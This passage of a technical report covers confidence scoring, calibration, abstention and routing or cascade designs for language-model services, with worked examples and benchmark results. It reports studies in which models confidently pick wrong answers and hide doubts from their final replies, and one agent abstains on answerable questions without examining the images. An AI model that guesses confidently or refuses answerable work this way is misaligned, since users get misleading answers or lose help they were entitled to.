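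| Agreement, semantic entropy | Repeated samples | Several more answers | After the last sample |
| Internal activations | Weights and labelled training questions | Little after training | Before or during the answer |
| Outside check | Something to test against | Varies widely | After the answer |

### Measuring how good a signal is

Confidence scores can be too high or too low overall, and they can also fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Expected calibration error* measures the first problem. Answers are grouped by confidence, often into ten bins, and the error is the average gap between each bin's mean confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin.

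*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose three signals score the same ten answers, of which five are right.

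| Signal | Scores of the right answers | Scores of the wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 for all five | 0.5 for all five | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.99 for all five | 0.91 for all five | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Signal A gives five answers a score of 0.9, and three of them are right, so the gap between score and accuracy is 0.3. It gives another five a score of 0.6, and two of them are right, so the gap is 0.2. The average gap is 0.25. The AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 25 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 9 pairs and ties in 12. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60.

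Signal B is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which questions to answer. Signal C is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.95 would separate every right answer from every wrong one. Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a score separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues' margin had an average AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 depending on the model and dataset.

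### Turning a raw score into a probability

Platt scaling corrects the calibration by passing the raw score s through an S-shaped curve:

p = σ(a·s + b)

Here σ is the same function as in the Rasch model. The operator collects answers already graded right or wrong, and a standard fitting routine finds the a and b that make those grades most likely. For signal A, the result is a = 2.70 and b = −2.03, which turns a score of 0.9 into 0.60 and a score of 0.6 into 0.40, matching the shares that were right. A new answer with a score of 0.75 would get 0.50. (Ten answers are far too few for a real fit.)

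The correction can change the decision. With errors priced at $2 and abstaining at $0.10, the cheapest model in the earlier example should answer only if its probability of being correct is at least 0.634. A raw score of 0.9 meets that threshold, but the corrected value of 0.60 doesn't. At 0.60, answering would be worth about −$0.20, compared with −$0.10 for abstaining.

As long as a is positive, the curve keeps the answers in the same order, so signal A's AUROC stays at 0.60. Platt scaling can't help signal B, because signal B gives every answer the same score. Switchcraft uses Platt scaling.

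### Confident picks when every option is wrong

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested what models do when the right answer is missing. Each question shows a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, and asks which of five statements describes what the earlier case decided. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir also replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" was correct.

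In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna also stated its confidence. When the right statement was missing, it picked one of the others 60 percent of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91 in these wrong picks. Its calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 on the same questions for two "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

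Like signal C, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence was far too high but still usable with a high enough threshold. Abstaining whenever it was below 0.90 cut the model's wrong picks to about the level Demir achieved by using a decision model to veto answers.

The main test didn't ask for stated confidence. The table shows five of its ten models.

| Model | Picked a statement when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
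|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |

Jev makes the fewest wrong picks partly because it abstains so readily. Combining two models worked better than relying on Gemini alone. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gave the same one, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of all questions, at about 1 percent more cost, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the right statement was present rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. The text-writing models ran at their lowest available reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one.

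### Do models decline when they should?

Some designers may hope to skip the scores and let the model decide when to decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 models on 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These fall into six groups: answers nobody knows, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. A reply counts as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty, asks for details or points out the gap. Another language model grades the replies, and its grades matched human labels 88 percent of the time.

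Models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset and almost none in a medical one, with the others in between. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24 percent on average, though this figure comes from only two pairs of models. Models trained this way often expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of the final answer. Models with and without this training did better when a system prompt described when to abstain.

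Those models are now old, but newer tests support some of the findings. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared open reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions and with 83 people. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than both. When information was missing, their reasoning mentioned the gap within roughly the first quarter and then continued. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that higher reasoning settings lowered abstention across the GPT 5.4 family on instructions for robots.

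Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked 27 models about items added to Minecraft after a cut-off date. Neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often models said they didn't know the answer. Without retrieved documents, turning on reasoning made 8 of 13 models say this less often and none say it more often. In many of the cases where a model stopped saying it didn't know, it instead denied that something existed, such as copper horse armour. If such denials also count as abstaining, the findings on reasoning and release date change, so part of the effect depends on the grading, but for a service a false denial is still an error.

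A single round of document retrieval led to more admissions in 38 of 40 configurations. Letting the model ask for further searches then reduced admissions in 30 of the 40, while average accuracy rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 percent.

The latest models can also decline too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests AI agents on questions about satellite images, including 12 for which the evidence is insufficient. Each model ran those 12 questions three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs, and GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8 percent of runs on answerable questions that required it to recognise something in an image. In 95 percent of those abstentions, it hadn't looked at an image. GPT-6 Sol declined only 4.6 percent of the same type of question. Twelve questions are too few to show that the older problem of answering without enough evidence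 has gone away, but GPT-6 Astra's results do show that a model can abstain on every unanswerable question and still judge poorly when to abstain.

### When offering "unknown" makes things worse

Adding an "unknown" option to the prompt lets a model decline to answer, but can make it decline too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this effect "abstention inflation" in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave three models logic problems whose answer was always true or false. With "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5 percent of the time and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, the extra option made little difference.

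The word used for abstaining made little difference. The models chose "Cerulean" or "Triangular" almost as often when researchers offered those instead, and one model described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When asked why they had abstained, the models attributed this to the question at least 94.6 percent of the time.

The researchers then took the questions on which the models had abstained and asked them again without that option. The models got about 66 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. If a model solves a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so 66 percent accuracy corresponds to solving about a third of them (k = 0.32). Whether a model should have answered depends on how much an error costs. If abstaining costs $0.10, a 0.66 probability of being right is just enough when an error costs $2, but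 well short of the 0.82 required when an error costs $5.

Madhusudhan and colleagues found that the prompt also matters when models abstain too little. GPT-5 abstained on 4.9 percent of unanswerable questions about images under a standard prompt, and on 39.0 percent when the prompt also asked for a confidence score. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 68.3 to 62.8 percent. An abstention rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and changing the prompt requires measuring the rate again.

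### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. The first part concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model can't work out some facts, such as birthdays, because they follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

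The second part explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The cost rule has the same flaw. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth offered at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

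"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than t. A target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9 points, and 0.75 means 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The paper recommends that the leading benchmarks adopt this scoring, because adding one more hallucination test won't change what developers compete on.

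AbstentionBench provides some support. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one model family through successive stages of training and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. They suggest that the clear-cut reward is responsible, but they didn't test this by training a second version with a different reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that several newer training methods distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, while evaluation still mostly doesn't.

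### What training has achieved

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) uses agreement among samples as a training signal. The model answers each question ten times and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure". It earns a reward for labeling an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten, counting that answer, share its meaning, and for labeling it "unsure" if fewer do. A separate reward for correct answers discourages the model from settling on one wrong answer.

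An and Xu trained Llama3-8B on one set of questions and tested it on three others. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge set, the original model answered 68.4 percent of questions correctly. After this training, it answered 61.7 percent correctly and marked those answers "sure". With R-Tuning, an older method, that figure was only 26.3 percent, even though R-Tuning had scored best on An and Xu's combined measure of reliability for the type of question used in training. A model that learns to abstain on one kind of question may therefore abstain far too often on another.

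Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded a model for stopping once it had established that information was missing. This improved abstention performance by 14.7 percent on average and made the reasoning 44 percent shorter. They tested only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on new questions from the same two benchmarks they had used for training.

Some improvements don't require retraining the model. Liu and colleagues used their probes to monitor a model as it reasoned and intervene when a problem looked unsolvable. For Qwen3-14B, this raised abstention on unsolvable problems from 54 to 78 percent and lowered accuracy on solvable ones from 66.6 to 65.0 percent.

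An abstention is more useful to a model selection system if software can recognise it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to write "I don't know" in a fixed format. A cascade could check for that exact text and move to the next model, without using another model to interpret the reply.

### Choosing a signal and setting the threshold

If a program can check the answer, that check should come first. For questions with a fixed list of options, token probabilities or a decision model are cheap and avoid most of the problem with wording. For short factual answers from a closed model, measuring agreement among samples is worth trying if the model is cheap. In the three-model example, ten samples from the cheapest model cost $0.01, the same as one answer from the middle model. Ten samples from the most expensive model cost $1, which is as much as a right answer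 is worth.

Agreement between samples works poorly for long texts, since two reports on the same subject rarely imply each other, so nearly every sample ends up in its own group. Having a second model check individual claims is more practical. An operator that runs its own models can train confidence tokens or probes. Stated confidence is easy to add anywhere and makes a reasonable first baseline, as long as the system treats it as a raw score, not a probability.

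All these signals need labelled data from the task, meaning real questions, the models' answers, and judgements of which are right. If the operator uses the data to calibrate the scores, it can calculate the threshold from the prices. Otherwise, it can try different thresholds on the data and keep the one with the best total value. Demir chose thresholds on 30 percent of the questions and reported results on the other 70 percent, because testing a threshold on the data used to choose it overstates its performance. Conformal methods use labelled data to put a limit on the error rate.

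The calibration data should include questions that the models can't answer. Accuracy in Demir's test fell by 10 to 19 points when the correct option was removed from some questions, so confidence scores calibrated on the original questions could be too high by about that much. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) asks every question twice, once with the correct option and once without, which shows how often a model abstains needlessly and how often it picks a wrong answer.

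A model's results on one task are a poor guide to its results on another. In *EarthRecord*, Claude Haiku 5.5 abstained in 32 of 36 runs where the evidence was insufficient, and GPT-6 Luna in 33. In Demir's legal test, Haiku chose "none" on only 19 percent of the questions where it was the right answer, and Luna on 33 percent.

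## Routers that can decline before any model runs

Most of the confidence signals in the previous section need at least one answer from a model. A router has only the question, so it must rely on the results of earlier, similar questions. Switchcraft, Microsoft's router for AI agents, turned away more than half of the impossible questions in its main test this way, but almost none of those from an unfamiliar source.

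### How Switchcraft decides

Agarwal and colleagues ran all eight models in the pool on 99,125 requests for about $2,300 and graded each tool call against a reference call. They then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on about four fifths of the results. For each new request, DistilBERT scores every model, and Platt scaling corrects the scores to give p_m, the estimated chance that model m will make the right call. A separate logistic regression uses these eight probabilities to estimate p_0, the chance that every model will fail.

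Switchcraft then applies three rules in order:

1. If p_0 is at least 0.75, abstain.
2. Otherwise, use the cheapest model whose p_m is at least 0.90.
3. If no model reaches 0.90, use the one with the highest p_m.

"Cheapest" means the lowest average cost per question, not the lowest list price. Qwen-3.5-9B has the lowest list price in the pool but costs 23 percent more per question than GPT-5-nano because it uses more tokens.

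Multiplying the eight chances of failure would be a simpler way to get p_0, but it works only if the models fail independently. In the test set, their individual failure rates ranged from 24 to 64 percent. If those failures were independent, all eight models would fail on about one question in 10,000, but they all failed on one in seven. The predicted chances of success already reflect some of this clustering, since they all fall on hard requests, and the logistic regression can capture more of it from past results.

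The last rule means that Switchcraft sometimes sends a request to a model that, by its own estimate, will probably fail. If p_0 is 0.70 and the model most likely to be right has a 0.25 chance, the request still goes to that model. At the prices used earlier, with an error costing $2, Chow's rule would decline any request for which that chance is below about 0.63. Answering at 0.25 makes sense only if an error costs no more than about $0.47, which seems low for an agent that might sell shares instead of buying them.

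Agarwal and colleagues set the thresholds by testing pairs on held-back questions, rather than deriving them from penalties for errors. They chose the pair that did best on decisive questions, among those with an estimated average cost of at most $1.70 per 1,000 requests and an abstention rate of at least 55 percent on impossible questions. An operator who has set penalties for errors could run the same search to maximise total value instead.

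### What the counts show

The researchers report three measures of accuracy:

- *Answer accuracy* is the share of all questions that get a right answer. Every abstention counts as wrong.
- *Routing accuracy* also counts an abstention as right if every model fails the question.
- *Decisive accuracy* is the share of right answers among decisive questions, which only some models solve.

The test set had 9,746 questions.

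| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 7,628 |
| Correct abstention: every model fails | 793 |
| Missed abstention: every model fails, but the router picks one | 600 |
| False abstention: at least one model would have been right | 85 |
| Wrong model: another model would have been right | 640 |

These counts give

answer accuracy = 7,628 / 9,746 = 78.3%

routing accuracy = (7,628 + 793) / 9,746 = 86.4%

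All eight models were right on 2,619 questions and none was right on 1,393. On the other 5,734, some models were right and others were wrong, so the choice of model mattered. Switchcraft got 5,011 of those right, or 87.4 percent.

The quality of its abstentions follows from the same table:

share of impossible questions = (793 + 600) / 9,746 = 14.3%

share of these caught = 793 / 1,393 = 56.9%

precision of abstention = 793 / (793 + 85) = 90.3%

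The share of impossible questions the router caught is just above the 55 percent minimum the researchers had set, so it partly reflects their choice of target. The precision is more informative, because the router turned away only 1 percent of the answerable questions to catch that many.

Switchcraft answered 91 percent of the questions and got 14.0 percent of those wrong. If it had also answered the 878 questions it declined, its error rate would have been about 21 percent. Nearly half of its actual errors (600 of 1,240) were on impossible questions that it failed to decline.

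At the earlier prices, each correct abstention saves $1.90 by replacing a $2 error with a $0.10 disappointment, and each false one loses at most $1.10. The 793 correct abstentions therefore save about $1,507, and the 85 false ones lose at most $94.

The router made the wrong decision on 63 percent of the questions that only one model could answer, compared with 43 percent of the impossible questions.

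### Cost, and where the gains come from

The best single model was GPT-5.3-chat. The table compares it with several versions of Switchcraft's decision rules, all using the same trained classifier.

| Policy | Answer accuracy | Routing accuracy | Decisive accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat for everything | 75.6% | 75.6% | 82.9% | $6.62 |
| Raw scores, threshold 0.5, no abstention | 73.3% | 73.3% | 79.0% | $1.16 |
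| Calibrated scores, threshold 0.85, no abstention | 77.9% | 77.9% | 86.8% | $2.56 |
| Calibrated scores, threshold 0.90, abstention | 78.3% | 86.4% | 87.4% | $2.75 |
| As above, but ignoring cost | 79.8% | 87.9% | 89.9% | $4.36 |

The standard version, in the fourth row, costs 59 percent less than GPT-5.3-chat, and its answer accuracy is 2.6 percentage points higher. Its routing accuracy is 10.8 points higher, but 8.1 of those points come from correct abstentions. GPT-5.3-chat, used alone, could not get credit for abstaining, so answer accuracy is the fairer comparison.

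Without calibration and a tuned threshold, the router was less accurate than GPT-5.3-chat. Adding both raised answer accuracy by 4.6 points and roughly doubled the cost. Abstention indirectly added another 0.35 points because declined questions cost nothing, which left more of the budget for applying a stricter threshold to the rest.

In the last row, the threshold is 1.0, which practically no model can reach, so every question that Switchcraft doesn't decline goes to the model most likely to be right. This version is the most accurate and still 34 percent cheaper than GPT-5.3-chat.

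These costs include nothing for abstentions. If the agent sends all 878 declined questions to GPT-5.3-chat instead, at that model's average price, the total rises to about $3.35 per 1,000 questions and the saving falls from 59 to about 49 percent.

### What happened on unfamiliar requests

Agarwal and colleagues kept one dataset, Glaive, out of training and tuning. Its 83,814 requests are easier than those in the main test, and only 6.8 percent of them were too hard for every model. Switchcraft still chose well among the models. The ones it picked answered 89.2 percent of requests correctly, at about a seventh of the cost of using GPT-5.4, the best single model, which answered 88.5 percent correctly.

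On Glaive, however, Switchcraft declined only 2.8 percent of the 5,723 requests that no model could answer, or about 160. It also declined about 340 that some model could have answered, so the precision of its abstentions fell from 90 percent to about a third. Abstention worked this poorly even though a quarter of Glaive's records repeat text from one of the training datasets.

The paper says that abstention "fails safe" here because the router wrongly declined only 0.4 percent of answerable requests. That reassures an operator who worries about losing good answers. But the router also sent 97 percent of the impossible requests to a model that got them wrong, which is dangerous for a user who relies on the router to stop bad tool calls.

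One possible explanation is that the router learned which types of request tend to fail in its training data rather than how to recognise a hopeless request in general. The main test included 100 simple single-turn requests, none of which were impossible, and FunReason-MT, a set of multi-step tasks with tools such as file systems and messaging, where almost a quarter were impossible.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend recalibrating abstention on a small labelled sample of the new workload, without retraining the classifier. They don't report testing this on Glaive. It could help, because a precision of a third is still about five times what random abstention would achieve, so the scores contain some information. But if precision stayed at a third, catching half of the impossible requests would also turn away about 5,700 answerable ones.

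The sample can't be too small either. Running all eight models on 500 requests would cost about $12 at the original data's average cost, but only about 34 of those requests would be impossible if the new workload resembled Glaive. Someone would also have to write the reference calls.

### Telling an ambiguous question from a hard one

Switchcraft does not distinguish between questions that are too hard for its models and questions that are too unclear for anyone to answer reliably. The difference matters when a stronger model or a person is available, because neither can help much with a question that has no single right answer.

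Some of Switchcraft's impossible questions may be unclear or have reference answers that are wrong or too strict. When the researchers gave the 878 declined questions to two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, each got only about 40 right. In one dataset, the researchers had already corrected the reference answers for 71 of 506 conversation turns and added missing details, mostly years, to 86.

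Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose a router that treats the two cases differently. It chooses between a cheap model, an expensive "oracle" that makes the best possible prediction, and abstaining. The task is to assign one of a fixed set of labels, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Experts sometimes disagree about the label, so even the oracle has some expected loss. This is the *irreducible loss*, IL. The extra loss from using the cheap model instead is the *reducible loss*, RL. If the oracle charges a fee α and abstaining costs β, then

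cost of using the cheap model = IL + RL

cost of escalating = IL + α

cost of abstaining = β

The router takes the option with the lowest cost. Escalating beats the cheap model when RL is greater than α, and abstaining beats escalating when IL is greater than β − α. For example, if the loss is the chance of a wrong label, α is 0.05 and β is 0.30, then escalating beats the cheap model when RL is greater than 0.05, and abstaining beats escalating when IL is greater than 0.25.

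| Question | IL | RL | Cheap model | Escalate | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Cheap model |
| Hard but clear | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Escalate |
| Ambiguous | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.30 | Abstain |

The cheap model is wrong half the time on both the hard question and the ambiguous one. A router that considered only the model's confidence would treat the two questions the same.

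Separating the two losses takes more than one label per question. Suppose the cheap model gives "yes" and "no" about equal probability on a group of questions, and half of the experts' labels are "yes". The experts may all agree on each question, with "yes" the answer to half of them, or they may be evenly split on every question. With one label per question, these cases look identical. With two independent labels per question, the two labels always match if the experts agree, but match only half the time if the experts are split.

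Peale and colleagues therefore collect several labels for each calibration question and sort the questions into bins by the cheap model's answer and confidence. They calculate the average IL and RL in each bin and apply them to any new question that falls there. The fee and the abstention penalty enter only at the last step, so an operator can change either without retraining anything. They also prove that their method's loss exceeds that of the best rule that uses only the cheap model's prediction by at most B·ε, where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how far the estimated mix of expert opinion in each bin is from the true mix.

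On artificial data, where the researchers controlled the ambiguity, their router clearly beat one that escalated whenever total uncertainty was high. On three real datasets with between 5 and 100 human labels per item, the two did about equally well once the cheap model was calibrated. There, reducible loss mostly rose and fell with total loss, so separating them added little. The researchers advise checking for this before building such a router. On one of the datasets, SNLI, allowing all three actions led to a lower overall cost than allowing only two.

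A more basic limit for the questions in this report is that the method doesn't account for whether the expensive model knows the answer. Adam Kalai's dissertation has only one title, so a question about it has zero irreducible loss, and the router would tend to escalate it. If the expensive model also invents a title, the fee is wasted. Peale and colleagues allow for imperfect experts, but only if the operator can calculate an expert's expected loss from the true spread of labels on each question. For a dissertation title, that spread puts all the weight on one answer whether or not the expensive model knows it, so the operator can't use it to calculate the model's expected loss.

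The router also needs the cheap model's prediction before it can decide. Getting that prediction costs little if the cheap model is a small classifier, but if it is a language model, the service pays for an answer before the router decides.

### A threshold that rises with the size of the pool

*ADAPT* addresses the more limited problem of whether any of several specialised services covers a question's subject. A scoring model rates how well the question matches a short description of each service. The router then calculates

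gap = highest score − median score

If the gap is above a threshold, the question goes to the best-matching specialist. Otherwise it goes to a general service. The paper calls the second case abstaining, though the general service still answers.

The difficulty is that the gap for off-topic questions grows as the operator adds specialists. The paper leaves the cause open, but chance is a likely one: with more descriptions to compare, an unrelated question is more likely to resemble one of them, which raises the highest score but not the median. ADAPT therefore raises the threshold with the number of specialists, K:

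T(K) = c0 + c1·ln K

Each doubling of K raises the threshold by about 0.69·c1. To find the two constants for a scoring model, the researchers used 100 off-topic questions and pools of three to eight specialists. For each pool size, they found the value that 90 percent of the off-topic gaps fell below, then fitted the curve to these values. This method requires no labelled questions for the specialists.

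In the main test, the specialists covered academic subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, and the off-topic questions came from banking and everyday requests. With three specialists, a fixed threshold rejected between 89 and 97 percent of the off-topic questions, depending on the scoring model. The next table shows the results with 14 specialists, a number the researchers hadn't used to fit the curve.

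| Scoring model | Off-topic rejected, fixed threshold | Off-topic rejected, rising threshold | Sent to the right specialist, fixed threshold | Sent to the right specialist, rising threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 32.0% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 68.4% |
| Reason-ModernColBERT | 66.0% | 93.7% | 71.6% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B | 46.3% | 80.7% | 82.6% | 81.5% |

An operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily miss the problem. The rising threshold improved overall accuracy by just 2 to 5 points, because 1,400 of the 1,700 test questions belonged to a specialist. The same constants also worked fairly well for nine medical specialties, where six scoring models rejected 74 to 99 percent of off-topic questions. The method may fail in much larger pools, because the gaps for on-topic and off-topic questions move closer together as K grows, and no threshold can separate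 them once they overlap.

A similar effect probably occurs in any router that accepts whichever model scores above a threshold. Suppose each model has a 2 percent chance of getting a falsely high score on an impossible question. If these errors are independent, at least one of three models will get such a score about 6 percent of the time, and at least one of 14 about 25 percent of the time. An operator who adds models to a pool should therefore retest the threshold. Switchcraft has to be retrained whenever its pool changes, so its operators are unlikely to forget this.

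### What a router can detect without an answer

| Router | What it uses for a new question | What it needs beforehand | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchcraft | The request and the available tools | Graded results from every model | Familiar types of request that defeat the whole pool | Unfamiliar types |
| Peale and colleagues' router | The cheap model's prediction | Several labels per question | Questions on which experts disagree | Clear questions that the expensive model also gets wrong |
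| ADAPT | The question and the service descriptions | About 100 off-topic questions | Subjects that no specialist covers | Questions that the right specialist gets wrong |

Only Switchcraft tries to estimate whether the whole pool will fail. ADAPT would probably send the request for a proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function straight to a mathematics specialist, because the subject matches so well. Peale and colleagues' router would escalate it, because mathematicians wouldn't disagree about whether a proof is valid.

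Even on familiar types of question, a router like Switchcraft can only estimate how often similar questions succeed. "What was the title of Claude Shannon's master's thesis?" is worded almost the same as the question about Kalai's dissertation, but Shannon's thesis is famous and most models probably know its title. A small classifier that has learned little about either person would give the two questions nearly the same chance of success. Asking a model each question several times would be more likely to tell them apart, but the service would have to pay for those answers before deciding whether to decline.

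## Cascades that can stop at any stage

A cascade has to generate at least one answer to every question, but it can then use that answer's confidence score as well as the question. Zellinger and colleagues describe cascades in which a very low score from any model makes the whole system decline to answer. They call this *early abstention* when it happens before the question reaches the last model.

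### Two thresholds for each model

Take a cascade C of k models, M_1 → M_2 → … → M_k. When M_1 has answered, its confidence score Φ_1 determines what happens next:

C returns M_1's answer if Φ_1 > φ_1

C returns the result of M_2 → … → M_k if ξ_1 ≤ Φ_1 ≤ φ_1

C abstains if Φ_1 < ξ_1

The definition is recursive, so the shorter cascade applies the same three lines to M_2. The last model can't pass the question on, so it has only the lower threshold, ξ_k. A cascade of k models therefore has 2k − 1 thresholds.

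Suppose a small model has confidence thresholds of 0.20 and 0.85, and a large model after it has a threshold of 0.63. If the small model's confidence is 0.90, the user gets its answer. If it is 0.10, the system abstains without running the large model. If it is 0.50, the system runs the large model and gives the user that model's answer only if its confidence is above 0.63.

The best thresholds are those that minimise

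loss = P(wrong answer) + λc · E[cost] + λa · P(abstention)

where P(wrong answer) is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, and λc and λa express how much cost and abstention matter compared with an error. The prices from earlier sections fit this formula if λc = 1/(V + W) and λa = (V + A)/(V + W). With V, W and A at $1, $2 and $0.10 as before, λc is 0.33 per dollar and λa is 0.37. The last model should then abstain when its chance of being wrong is above 0.37. This is the threshold of 0.63 in the example, and it ignores the model's fee because the system has already paid it.

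Testing every combination of thresholds soon becomes slow. Zellinger and colleagues instead use about 300 training questions to fit a statistical model of how each AI model's confidence scores are distributed and how they depend on the previous model's score. This gives smooth formulas for the error rate, cost and abstention rate, so a standard optimiser can search for the thresholds with the lowest loss while keeping each ξ below its φ. The researchers repeat the search over a grid of values for λc and λa because services have different priorities.

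### Why low confidence in a small model predicts errors in a large one

Early abstention can work only if the small model's score helps predict whether the large model will be right. In *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, Zellinger and Thomson (2024) found that it does on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The confidence of Llama 3 8B predicted the accuracy of the 70B and 405B versions as well as its own. The larger models did better on difficult questions, but the same questions tended to be hard for all three.

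For example, suppose a small model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and a large model gets 15 wrong. The small model has low confidence on 40 questions, which include 24 of its own errors and 12 of the large model's. If the cascade passes these 40 on, it makes 6 errors on the questions it keeps and 12 on the rest, or 18 in total. Passing on 40 questions at random would produce 24 errors on average. The 2024 paper gives a general formula for the difference:

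change in error rate = Cov(D, large model wrong) − Cov(D, small model wrong)

Here D is 1 if the cascade passes the question on and 0 otherwise, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two things tend to happen together. In the example, the change is 0.06 − 0.12 = −0.06, which matches the fall from 24 errors to 18. If the large model's errors had been unrelated to the small model's confidence, the fall would have been twice as large.

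The same correlation that makes escalation less useful also makes early abstention possible. The large model gets 30 percent of the 40 difficult questions wrong, compared with 5 percent of the others. Some of the 40 are therefore likely to end in abstention anyway, after the operator has paid to run both models.

Zellinger and colleagues tested how well smaller models' scores predict abstention by the last model in the cascade. They set the last model to abstain on the 20 or 30 percent of questions where it was least confident, and trained a classifier to predict these abstentions from the smaller models' scores. The classifier could often identify a small share of the abstentions with high precision.

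The paper illustrates the benefit with a large model that abstains on 30 percent of questions. The smaller models predict 20 percent of these abstentions (the recall), and 80 percent of their predictions are correct (the precision). Out of 1,000 questions:

correctly stopped early = 300 × 0.20 = 60

wrongly stopped early = 60 × 0.20/0.80 = 15

The system stops early on 75 questions, or 7.5 percent. If each of these costs a tenth of the usual amount, the total cost falls by 6.75 percent, to 0.925 + 0.075/10 = 0.9325 of what it was. The abstention rate rises from 30 to 31.5 percent, because the large model would have answered 15 of the 75.

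Whether early abstention is worthwhile depends on the large model's fee. At $0.10 per call, skipping 75 calls saves $7.50. If the large model would have got 80 percent of the 15 lost answers right, each was worth $0.40 on average at the earlier prices, which is $0.50 more than abstaining. Losing them also costs $7.50, so early abstention breaks even. It would gain $7.50 at a fee of $0.20 and lose $3.75 at a fee of $0.05.

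### What early abstention achieved in tests

Zellinger and colleagues compared early abstention with letting only the last model abstain, using 16 pairs of models on six benchmarks. The table shows the average effect of letting the small model abstain.

| Benchmark | Loss | Errors | Cost | Abstention rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −1.2% | −6.8% | −4.1% | +3.7 |
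| MedMCQA (medical exams) | −1.9% | −1.6% | −11.1% | +2.2 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | −3.2% | −3.2% | −15.2% | +3.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | +2.0% | −1.4% | −7.5% | +2.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.7% | −2.4% | −19.7% | +2.5 |
| XSum (news summaries) | −7.3% | −14.6% | −20.3% | +11.0 |
| Average | −2.2% | −5.0% | −13.0% | +4.1 |

Without XSum, the average reduction in loss would be only 1.2 percent. Early abstention increased the loss in 25 of the 96 combinations of model pair and benchmark, including 11 of the 16 on TriviaQA. The largest increase was 16.9 percent, for GPT-4o Mini followed by GPT-4o on TriviaQA. On GSM8K, the loss rose by 11.8 percent for a 32B Qwen2.5 coding model followed by the 72B general model. Perfectly fitted thresholds would never increase the loss, because setting the small model's lower threshold to zero turns early abstention off. The increases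 probably occurred because thresholds fitted to 300 questions don't always suit new ones.

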